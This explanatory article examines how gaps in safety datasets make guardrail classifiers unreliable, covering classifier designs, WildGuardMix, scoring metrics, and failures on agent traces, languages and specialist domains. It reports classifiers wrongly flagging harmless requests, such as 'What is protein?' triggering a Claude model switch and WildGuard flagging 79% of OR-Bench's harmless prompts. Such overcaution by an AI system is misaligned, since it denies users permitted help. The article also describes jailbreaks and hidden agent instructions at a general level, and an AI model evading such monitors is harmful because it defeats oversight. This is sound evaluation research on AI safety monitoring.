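# How gaps in safety datasets limit the reliability of guardrail classifiers

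## How guardrail classifiers are built and scored

A guardrail classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe under a policy, a set of written rules defining unsafe content. Companies that build products on large language models use the label to decide whether to block a message, let it pass or send it for human review. The classifier usually learns from a safety dataset, a collection of labelled example texts, and its developers then score it on other labelled texts, mostly from public datasets. Those scores are the main public evidence of how well a classifier works, but they can only reflect the kinds of text in those datasets.

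### Where the classifier sits

A product can screen what goes into its main model, what comes out of it, or both. An input guard that blocks a prompt early also saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard catches harm that the prompt gives no sign of. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (a June 2026 comparison by a company that tests AI models) gives the example of a media generator that returns an inappropriate image in response to a harmless request. Screening the output can delay the response, because the system may have to hold text back until the classifier has checked it.

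Language models are also trained to refuse some requests themselves, and these refusals are easy to confuse with a classifier's. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, software that calls Claude receives the stop reason "refusal" and a policy category such as "cyber" when a classifier stops a response midway. If Claude itself declines, the software receives an ordinary text reply. Testing how often a model itself refuses therefore reveals little about the classifier used with it.

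Classifiers check every user request to Claude Fable, a family of highly capable public models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they check files, web results and stored memory as well as the user's latest message. If they flag a request as involving offensive hacking or a large part of biology, a less capable Claude model may answer instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers also flag harmless requests. Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch in June 2026, though the same question later got a normal answer.

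### Three designs

Most current guardrail classifiers are themselves language models. Developers take a general model, often with a few billion parameters, and fine-tune it (continue its training) on labelled examples until it writes a verdict such as "unsafe" instead of a reply. Meta's Llama Guard introduced this approach in 2023. Later examples include Qwen3Guard and the model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, which is Google's Gemma-3-4B fine-tuned on multilingual safety datasets containing text and images. Writing a verdict word by word is a slow way to answer a yes-or-no question. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text generator with an encoder, a network that processes the whole text at once and gives each possible label a probability. The GLiGuard model has 0.3 billion parameters and came within two points of the best larger guard's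 average score on prompts, with up to 16 times the throughput.

A second design takes the policy as part of its input. The operator writes the rules in plain language and the model labels each text under them, so the operator can change the policy without retraining the model. NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B and OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy, and that the reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything. For its own internal version, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that the model reviews. Labelled data therefore remains important with this design, and the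 operator still needs some to check whether the model applies the policy correctly.

A probe is a small classifier that works on another model's activations, the numbers a language model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. To build one, developers run labelled prompts through the main model, save the activations, and fit a small function that turns them into one score. The function can be as simple as a weighted sum, averaged over the tokens. Probes need the least compute of any option, adding almost none, because the main model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now screening for cyberattack requests in Gemini. It also reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

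Other probes differ mainly in which activations they use and when. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes probes that score a response as the model generates it and smooth the scores across neighbouring tokens, so that one isolated spike does not end the conversation. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built SIREN, which selects the most informative activations from every layer and feeds them to a classifier with about 14 million trainable parameters, on top of a model with 4 billion.

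### The making of WildGuardMix

Several of these systems, including GLiGuard and SIREN, use training data from WildGuardMix, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released in 2024. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe the dataset's construction in unusual detail, along with the WildGuard classifier they trained on it.

The researchers began with 13 kinds of harm under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. For each kind, they wrote narrow topics by hand, such as body shaming, and had GPT-4 generate requests on each topic that a language model should refuse. Software then removed near-duplicates. GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and harmless prompts that look alarming ("How do I build a bridge in business relationships with my clients?"). The alarming-looking prompts followed the ten categories of XSTest,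 an existing test set of such prompts. Many of the harmful and harmless prompts were then rewritten as jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards, with tactics taken from real chat logs. Finally, a range of language models wrote refusals and compliant answers to some of the prompts.

The training part holds 86,759 items. Added up by origin, they look like this:

| Origin of the prompt | Items | Share | Source of the harm label |
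|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, mostly from GPT-4 | 75,380 | 87% | The label the generation step aimed for, with GPT-4 checks |
| Existing sets of annotator-written prompts | 9,491 | 11% | GPT-4 |
| Real conversations with chatbots | 1,888 | 2% | OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter |

Human annotators checked 500 of the GPT-4 labels. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4 on 92% of items for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and only 82% for harmful responses. The labels on the real conversations seem less reliable. When Rao and colleagues tested the same Moderation API on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts with human labels, it came last of the seven tools by a wide margin. So some of the 944 real prompts it marked harmless are probably mislabelled.

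The researchers set aside 1,725 prompt-response pairs from the synthetic data as the test set, WildGuardTest. Three annotators labeled each pair, and the researchers used the majority label and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 over the set and rechecked each item where its label differed from the human one. Annotators' agreement on whether a prompt was harmful had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These labels are better than the training labels, but the prompts come from the same generators, and the test set contains no real conversations.

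In the same paper, the researchers retrained WildGuard without the real conversations, which made up 2% of the data. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) fell from 70.8 to 60.5 on ToxicChat, but only from 88.9 to 88.7 on WildGuardTest. Someone who saw only the WildGuardTest results would have concluded that the real conversations hardly mattered. The choice of base model made little difference, as the average score over five public prompt datasets stayed between 85.9 and 87.0 across six base models.

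### From a confusion matrix to a score

All the usual measures come from counting four kinds of outcome. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier produces this table, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 harmful and 900 harmless inputs, and it flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, here 80%, and the miss rate is the other 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 5%. Some sources instead report specificity, the share of harmless inputs that it doesn't flag, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision also depends on prevalence, the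 share of all inputs that are harmful, so it changes with the traffic even when recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 in the example is 0.71, which many papers print as 71. It does not count the 855 harmless prompts that the classifier correctly passed. Some papers report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the harmless class. The harmless class here scores 0.96, so the same classifier has a macro F1 of 0.84. Jiao and colleagues report macro F1, so their figures should not be compared directly with ordinary F1 figures from other papers.

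Many classifiers score each input between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system treats an input as harmful. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases misses. In the example, a higher threshold might flag 60 harmful prompts and 9 harmless ones. The false-positive rate would drop from 5% to 1% and the miss rate would double to 40%, but F1 would still be 0.71, even though the two settings would seem very different to users and to anyone worried about harm.

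Kramár and colleagues set their threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. They also tried using two thresholds, passing prompts with low probe scores, flagging those with high scores, and sending the uncertain ones in between to a full language model. This arrangement sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. WildGuard, by contrast, has no threshold to adjust because it gives three yes-or-no answers (harmful request, refusal, harmful response) and no score.

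AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one, so it doesn't require a fixed threshold. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A classifier with a high AUC can also miss a large share of harmful inputs at the threshold the operator uses.

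### Average F1 as the headline

Developers usually report F1 on each of several open datasets, then average the scores. Rao and colleagues gave WildGuard an average of 86.1 over five public sets of prompts, against 84.6 for GPT-4. WildGuard's scores ranged from 70.8 on ToxicChat to 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests. Two of the five sets, SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts) and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier cannot produce a false positive on either. Based on the counts of harmful and harmless prompts in the five sets, a classifier that flagged every prompt would average about 70, compared with 74.4 for the original Llama Guard.

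Averages also hide large differences between datasets. Jiao and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard caught 95% of the harmful items in SafeRLHF but 63% of those in Aegis. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reached an F1 of 99 on WildJailbreak and 83 on BeaverTails. False positive rates can vary even more. In measurements on the *WildGuard* page of Mozilla.ai's software documentation, WildGuard flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 79% of those in OR-Bench, both of which contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The same page includes a contamination warning for WildGuard's F1 of 0.956 on WildGuardMix, the dataset it was trained on.

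The 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis is a typical example. The company partnered with NVIDIA, which made several of the models tested (the Nemotron models), but says it did the analysis independently. It ran specialist guardrail classifiers, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models with a classification prompt on the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The headline figure averages the F1 scores from the three datasets with equal weight, so the 450 XSTest prompts count for as much as the 5,083 from ToxicChat. Some of the models can also judge responses, but this run left the response empty and scored only prompts.

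WildGuard has an advantage in the comparison because a third of its average F1 score comes from the test split of its own dataset, and another third comes from XSTest, whose categories were the model for some of its training prompts. Readers cannot see this from the average alone. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity, and describes the comparison as exploratory rather than a full benchmark. For products where a single miss may be unacceptable, such as clinical tools or child-safety systems, it advises giving more weight to recall on the harms specific to that field than to average F1. However, its charts break down the results only by dataset, not by type of harm.

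## What a dataset gap is and how it can make a classifier unreliable

A dataset gap is any way a safety dataset fails to represent the inputs a classifier will receive in use or the policy it will have to apply. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs in actual use, and the test distribution is the mix in the dataset used to score the classifier. It helps to compare the two distributions one stratum at a time, where a stratum is a group of similar inputs, such as requests for hacking help in French.

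A gap in the training data may cause a classifier to perform badly on the missing inputs. If the test data has the same gap, the developers may not find out.

### Five kinds of gap

A coverage gap is a category of cases with no or almost no examples. Datasets for testing the safety of agents (language models that act through software tools) have many such gaps. According to *StepGuard* (2026), each dataset covers only some sources of risk: AgentDojo concentrates on malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, and AgentHarm on jailbreaks. Harmless categories can be missing too. The paper also notes that existing datasets contain few cases in which an agent uses a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose, so they can't show how often a classifier would wrongly block such use.

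A dataset can also contain every stratum but in the wrong proportions. WildGuardTest has 48 prompts about cyberattacks and 40 about violence because its designers wanted roughly even coverage, but real users' requests are unlikely to divide that way. Training data can be much less even. Civil Comments, one of 12 datasets studied in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Its largest group has 31,282 of the 148,304 training examples and its smallest has 1,003. The paper treats rare groups and absent groups as different problems, since a model can only handle an absent group by applying what it learned from other groups.

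A dataset has a label gap when its labels are wrong or follow a different policy from the deployment's. For example, a music publisher might want to block requests for full song lyrics, but a dataset built for a general chatbot might label those requests harmless. Adding more examples labeled the same way would make the problem worse, because the classifier would learn the unwanted rule more thoroughly.

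Data also goes out of date as people change their vocabulary and their targets. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from Civil Comments and ran it on 6,500 comments from 2017. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose by 1.2 percentage points, to 7.7%, and attacks on people's identity became more common. An alarm that compared the overall wording of old and new comments did not go off. Its threshold may have been too high, since it also did not go off when the researchers switched to a hate speech dataset and the share of missed toxic comments rose by 13 points.

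The last kind of gap is contamination, where test items or close copies of them appear in the training data. A test set may then include a stratum but no new examples of it, and a classifier can score well using memorized examples. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) compared the words in each test prompt with those in every training prompt. It found that about 10% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset, were nearly identical to a prompt in WildGuardMix's training data. This may be because WildGuardMix includes prompts from an earlier Aegis training set.

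Overlap on this scale doesn't necessarily distort a score much. A classifier that labelled all of those near-copies correctly and got 82% of the whole test set right would still be getting 80% of the other prompts right. The effect also depends on which prompts repeat. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that 10.5% of the items in a collection of 18 prompt datasets were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Duplicates like these can make a false-positive rate look too low but can't inflate recall.

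These gaps often occur together. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces the classifier LLaDA-Guard and acknowledges that the model inherits the "coverage, label noise, and policy assumptions of the training data".

### How the mix of inputs changes recall

Let r(s) be a classifier's recall on stratum s. Let q(s) be that stratum's share of the harmful inputs in the test set, and p(s) its share of the harmful inputs in deployment. Then:

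measured recall = Σ q(s) r(s)

deployed recall = Σ p(s) r(s)

The symbol Σ means the sum over all strata. The classifier is the same in both lines and only the weights differ. Yang and colleagues similarly describe training and deployment data as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions.

Suppose a company tests a classifier mostly on single English requests, with some long English conversations and nothing in other languages:

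| Stratum | Share of harmful test inputs, q | Share of harmful deployed inputs, p | Recall, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single English requests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Long English conversations | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Other languages | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Measured recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.88. Deployed recall is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.715. The company would report a miss rate of 12% for a classifier that misses 28.5% of the harmful inputs it receives in deployment.

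Part of this difference comes from the wrong weights. If deployment contained only the two English strata, in a 5 to 3 ratio, recall would be 81.9%, about 6 points below the measured figure. The other 10 points or so come from the untested languages. If the company knows the deployment shares, it can correct the weights using its existing test results, but it needs examples in the other languages to correct for those.

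Without any examples from the untested stratum, the company can still set limits on deployed recall. Recall in that stratum must lie between 0 and 1, so deployed recall must lie between 0.655 and 0.855. The range is 20 points wide because the untested stratum makes up 20% of the harmful inputs. Even the top of the range is below 88%, so the company could already tell that its score was too high. In practice it may not know the untested share either, and would have to estimate the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next input belongs to a stratum absent from the sample.

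The same calculation works for the false-positive rate, with harmless strata in place of harmful ones.

These formulas assume that recall within each stratum is the same in the test as in deployment. Label gaps, outdated examples, contamination and overly broad strata can all break that assumption. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognised subsets, and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. A safety category such as violence could hide similar differences, for example between open threats and coded ones.

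### Gaps in training, in testing or in both

The consequences of a coverage gap depend on which dataset has it:

| | Test data include the stratum | Test data omit the stratum |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data include it** | The score shows how well the classifier handles it | Performance may be good, but it is unknown |
| **Training data omit it** | Any failure shows up in the score | Any failure stays hidden |

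A gap in the training data alone is the easiest to deal with. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which was trained on prompts and responses, on ATBench, a set of agent traces (records of an agent's steps and tool calls). The model's F1 was 85.2 on WildGuardTest prompts and 9.8 on ATBench. The average difference between its stated confidence and its accuracy also rose from 6 points to 49, so an operator who sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers could have let many of the errors through.

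Because ATBench exposed the failure, the researchers could use it to test a remedy. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, rewrote them as conversations and agent traces, and trained the model on these along with the original prompts and responses. F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4, and the score on WildGuardTest prompts hardly changed. Some of the gain came from special training objectives, but F1 still reached 46.7 without them. The new data may not explain all of that smaller improvement, because the researchers also replaced the model's written verdict with a classification layer. But when they removed one format at a time from the training data, agent traces proved especially important.

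Before tests made of agent traces existed, the lack of such traces was a gap in both training and testing. *AgentDoG* (2026) notes that developers trained and validated many guardrail classifiers mainly on single prompts or short dialogues. One of these classifiers, ShieldGemma, had a recall below 10% on agent traces, a weakness that good scores on prompts did not reveal.

A dataset gap can exist in the test set alone. WildGuard's training data include some prompts from real users, but its test set, WildGuardTest, has none. Removing those prompts from training therefore barely changed the WildGuardTest score, even though it made the classifier clearly worse on ToxicChat.

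When a stratum appears in both datasets, a classifier's performance on it can be measured but may still be poor. Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG, a small classifier that also highlights the words behind its verdict, on all of WildGuardMix. Its lowest F1 on any topic was 77.4, for social stereotypes and discrimination, even though that topic has 6,343 synthetic training prompts, more than any other named topic. Deciding what counts as a stereotype may be harder than recognising a request for violence, and more examples of the same kind may not help much.

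### From gaps to unreliability

The argument that dataset gaps make guardrail classifiers unreliable rests on four claims:

1. Safety datasets omit or under-represent some strata that occur in deployment.
2. Classifiers perform worse on those strata.
3. The strata are common enough, or the harm serious enough, for the loss to matter.
4. The test data have the same gaps, so published scores do not show the loss.

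A dataset gap can leave a classifier's reliability unknown even without evidence that the classifier performs worse on the missing inputs. That uncertainty can justify further testing, but it doesn't show that the classifier is bad. Collecting more training data would be a waste if the classifier already handled those inputs well.

Researchers often assume that classifiers perform worse on content that falls in a dataset gap. *ProGuard* (2025), which introduces a classifier for text and images, states that all existing guard models rely on predefined categories or policies and therefore struggle with risks outside them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives the assumption some theoretical support by showing, in a simplified mathematical model, that standard training can perform arbitrarily badly on under-represented groups. Standard training minimises average error, and a rare group contributes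 little to the average. But the result gives little indication of how often this happens.

Better training methods may not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods across more than 10,000 trained models and found that the methods improved performance on neglected groups only for certain kinds of shift.

### The unseen-topic experiment

Islam and Surdeanu directly tested whether a guardrail classifier fails on harms missing from its training data. They picked four of WildGuardMix's risk topics at random, removed their training examples, and trained LEG on the rest. They then compared this version with one trained on the full dataset, scoring how well each labelled test prompts from the four topics as safe or unsafe.

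They reported F1 scores, but it is possible to work out how many prompts LEG caught. Each topic contains only harmful prompts, so there can be no false positives. Precision is therefore 1, and F1 equals 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall. Combined with the number of prompts per topic in WildGuardTest, this gives a whole number of caught prompts for every score:

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic left out | Caught, topic in training | Caught, topic left out |
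|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Leaving out a topic made almost no difference in three of the four cases. Across all four, LEG caught 145 of 175 prompts instead of 155, and the copyright prompts account for the whole net loss. LEG caught only 45% of the copyright prompts; the 62.2 for copyright is a different measure. With 31 prompts, the 45% is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 29% to 62%), but a loss of ten prompts is hard to dismiss.

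So classifiers don't necessarily fail on whatever they have not seen. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe behaviour and doesn't depend on words tied to particular topics. They may be right, but the experiment leaves other explanations open because the unseen topics came from the same dataset as the training examples. GPT-4 wrote most of the prompts on every topic, following the same procedure and the same idea of harm. LEG could have learned how GPT-4 phrases harmful requests, which would help with a new topic from the same source but much less with requests from real users. When the researchers trained the same version of LEG on all of WildGuardMix and tested it on ToxicChat, its F1 was only 55.3.

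Some of the missing topics closely resembled topics that remained in the data. For example, the researchers removed "disseminating false or misleading information" but kept "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation". Some violent prompts may also have remained. The dataset's published topic counts cover its synthetic prompts but not the 9,491 prompts that human annotators wrote. One of those asks the reader to imagine a movie star they would kill without getting caught.

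Copyright has no such obviously related topic. A request to reproduce a chapter of a novel contains no threat or victim and looks much like an ordinary request for text. It is harmful because of a rule about ownership, which a classifier is unlikely to learn from examples of fraud or violence. This would explain why copyright was the exception, but it is a guess based on one topic.

### Why some unseen inputs are harder than others

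Fomin ran a similar experiment across datasets, and the result was less reassuring. The classifiers were probes on Llama 3.1 8B, trained to detect several kinds of malicious prompt. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plain harmful requests. The probes caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin left one of the two datasets out of training at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. The two datasets produce similar activations in the model, so examples from one could partly make up for the absence of the other.

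For two other categories, holding out every dataset that Fomin had assigned to the category lowered accuracy by one percentage point or less. Accuracy stayed at about 70% on the jailbreak datasets and 62% on the datasets of instructions hidden in emails, code or tool results. The jailbreak result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some mixed datasets that stayed in training also contained jailbreaks.

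These experiments suggest that a classifier's performance on a stratum missing from its training data depends on how closely the stratum resembles something in that data. Fraud prompts written by GPT-4 closely resembled LEG's training data. Copyright requests resembled it less, and an agent trace looks very different from the single prompts and responses used to train most guardrail classifiers. A list of missing categories is therefore a poor guide to where a classifier will fail, because the classifier may handle a new topic in a familiar style but miss a familiar harm in a new format.

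How much a failure matters still depends on the deployment. When the four topics were left out of training, LEG caught 91% of the test prompts on misinformation, fraud and violence, but only 45% on copyright. If copyright requests made up 5% of the harmful inputs to a general chatbot and the other topics kept their test proportions, LEG's recall would be 89%. If they made up half of the harmful inputs, as they might at a song-lyrics service, its recall would be 68%.

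## Harms, domains, languages and formats that datasets leave out

A classifier can often detect an unfamiliar harm if it resembles something in the training data. It therefore helps to know which inputs the datasets leave out, and how much those inputs differ from the ones they include. Some researchers have counted and mapped what the datasets contain. Others have tested classifiers on specialist subjects, languages other than English, comments about minority groups and prompts with documents attached.

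### What 144 datasets contain

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. They began with 44 datasets, added 51 that other people suggested, and found the remaining 49 by following references. The review covers text only and excludes datasets aimed at code-generation models.

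The clearest gap is in languages. Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are entirely in English and 10 are entirely in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one dataset each, and the other 16 datasets combine English with at least one more language. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English. The other 143 together cover 31 languages.

Very few of the datasets contain natural conversations between users and chatbots. About half are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and language models generated all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Röttger and colleagues point out that the growing interest in jailbreaks does not address vulnerable people who come to harm without malicious intent.

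Of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. A dataset sampled from an older one will lack the same kinds of harm unless someone adds them.

The review counts each dataset once, regardless of its size or how many developers use it. Most of the datasets are meant for testing chatbots, and only a few for building classifiers. Companies also have private data. Of 16 major model releases that reported safety results, 11 used undisclosed datasets. The review therefore describes publicly available data, which may differ from the data a given classifier was trained on.

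### Five benchmarks sorted by meaning

Comparing the harms that datasets cover is harder than counting datasets by language, because each dataset uses its own harm categories. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ignored these categories and grouped prompts by meaning across five benchmarks: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and GretelAI.

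First, a small language model turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A method called UMAP then reduced each list to two numbers, the prompt's position on a flat map. K-means clustering divided the prompts on the map into a chosen number of groups by assigning each one to the nearest group centre. Finally, GPT-4 labelled each group with a harm from the Aegis 2.0 list, based on four of the group's prompts.

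The researchers settled on six clusters. They list five: hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. The sixth appears to be controlled substances, which they mention separately. GretelAI's prompts were concentrated in privacy and WildGuardMix's in self-harm. The WildGuardMix result is surprising because its creators grouped harms under four headings, and self-harm is not one of them. Four prompts may have been too few to name a cluster reliably.

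To measure how well the clusters separate, Bennion and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each prompt i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. Then:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

The overall score is the average over all prompts. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the clusters overlap. The study's best setup scored 0.470. A prompt with that score is about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one, so the clusters are moderately distinct. The number of clusters is less certain, since a second method indicated five and the researchers chose six partly because they expected more categories.

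The score does not measure whether the benchmarks cover all the important harms. A harm that all five leave out adds no points to the map, so it cannot lower the score. Deleting the prompts that lie between two clusters would raise the score. The score also does not measure how much the benchmarks differ from one another, because five copies of the same benchmark could score just as high. It probably overstates how separate the harms are, since the researchers measured distances on the flattened map and chose their settings partly to get a high score.

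The study did find a large difference in format, with median prompt lengths of between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix. Some of the apparent differences in subject may be differences in length and style.

### Specialist domains

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail classifiers on rules from particular professions and industries. Its dataset has also circulated as PolyGuard, the name of an unrelated multilingual classifier.

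A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents, such as platform rules, bar association guidance and the EU AI Act. GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 specific rules from them. Language models with few safeguards then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same subject. The dataset contains more than 100,000 examples, about half of them harmful, across eight domains.

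These are some of the F1 scores, with the highest score that any of the 19 classifiers reached in each domain:

| Classifier | Messaging platforms | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity | Code generation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.5 | 39.0 | 5.3 |
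| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 51.3 | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| Best of all 19 | 76.8 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 89.1 | 64.0 | 67.9 |

Half of the examples are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67. No classifier reached that score on code generation, and only Granite Guardian 3B did on the EU AI Act. But specialist text is not always a problem, since WildGuard, a general-purpose classifier, did better on finance than on messaging platforms.

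Code generation and cybersecurity both involve software, but the best recall was 56% on code generation and 90% on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity examples concern malware, phishing and other attacks, which many safety datasets include. The code examples concern insecure programming patterns and biased implementations, and a request for insecure code can look like a request for ordinary code. Copyright requests may have been hard for LEG for the same reason.

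Recall alone can be misleading. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall in law, at 86.6%, but its F1 of 62.2 implies a precision of about 48%, meaning that slightly more than half of the legal text it flagged was harmless. Kang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not always better because the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version (48.5 against 42.3). But the smaller model's precision works out at about 50% in every domain, which is what guessing would give.

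Results also vary within a domain. On rules from Instagram, the average F1 across classifiers was 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. Newer classifiers have filled some of these gaps. F1 on Instagram's misinformation rules rose from 4.5 with the first version of Llama Guard to 69.2 with the fourth, but the fourth version did slightly worse on hate speech than the third.

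Kang and colleagues attribute the uneven scores to risks that developers under-represented. That is plausible, but they did not compare the scores with the classifiers' training data. A low score could also mean that the classifier's policy allows what the rule forbids. Since language models wrote the examples on request, some "harmful" ones may not break their rule. Most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, so the dataset itself under-represents other regions.

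### Languages other than English

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a multilingual classifier, a training set and a test set. The researchers built the training set of 1.91 million examples by machine-translating WildGuardMix from English into 16 other languages and adding 430,000 real conversations with chatbots. They translated WildGuardTest to make the test set of 29,000 items, and also compared PolyGuard with other classifiers on existing multilingual tests.

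The table gives F1 scores on two of those tests, MultiJail and XSafety. Both were originally meant for testing chatbots, so Kumar and colleagues used automatic labels:

| Classifier | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual | XSafety, English | XSafety, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 69.0 | 17.2 |
| Aegis Defensive | 90.9 | 79.5 | 66.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
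| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 |

MD-Judge and Aegis Defensive scored almost the same on MultiJail in English but 41 points apart in other languages, so an English score is a poor guide to which classifier will work outside English. Every classifier in the table, including PolyGuard, lost at least 30 points on XSafety.

Adding a language to the training data helps but doesn't guarantee good results. PolyGuard's training data covers 17 languages, including Thai but not Ukrainian, yet it caught only 46% of toxic tweets in Thai and 65% of toxic texts in Ukrainian. Training on Russian and Polish, which are closely related to Ukrainian, may have helped. However, the two tests come from different sources and may define toxicity differently.

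Translating an English dataset also carries over its mix of harms. The most common categories in WildGuardMix were non-violent crimes and hate, whereas in the real conversations they were sex crimes and sexual content. Kumar and colleagues trained separate versions of PolyGuard on each source. On the translated test set, the version trained only on translated data had an F1 of 85.0, while the version trained only on real conversations had 64.7. On a collection of outside toxicity and safety datasets, the version trained on real conversations did slightly better, catching 82.3% of harmful items compared with 79.8% for the other. The translated test set didn't show the benefit of training on real conversations because it contained none, which was also a problem with the original WildGuard's test set.

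People also mix languages in a single message, which linguists call code-switching. On one set of harmful prompts, MD-Judge's F1 score fell from 91.2 on the English versions to 50.0 on the code-switched ones. PolyGuard's fell from 94.1 to 88.6, and Llama Guard 3's hardly changed.

Translated tests don't show whether classifiers understand local subjects. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in seven Southeast Asian languages and English. For one part of the benchmark, translators hand-corrected translations of prompts from existing English datasets. For another, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about 1,338 local topics. The third part contains requests for content that promotes things people should not do in a particular country, such as fake news presenting a taboo act as acceptable.

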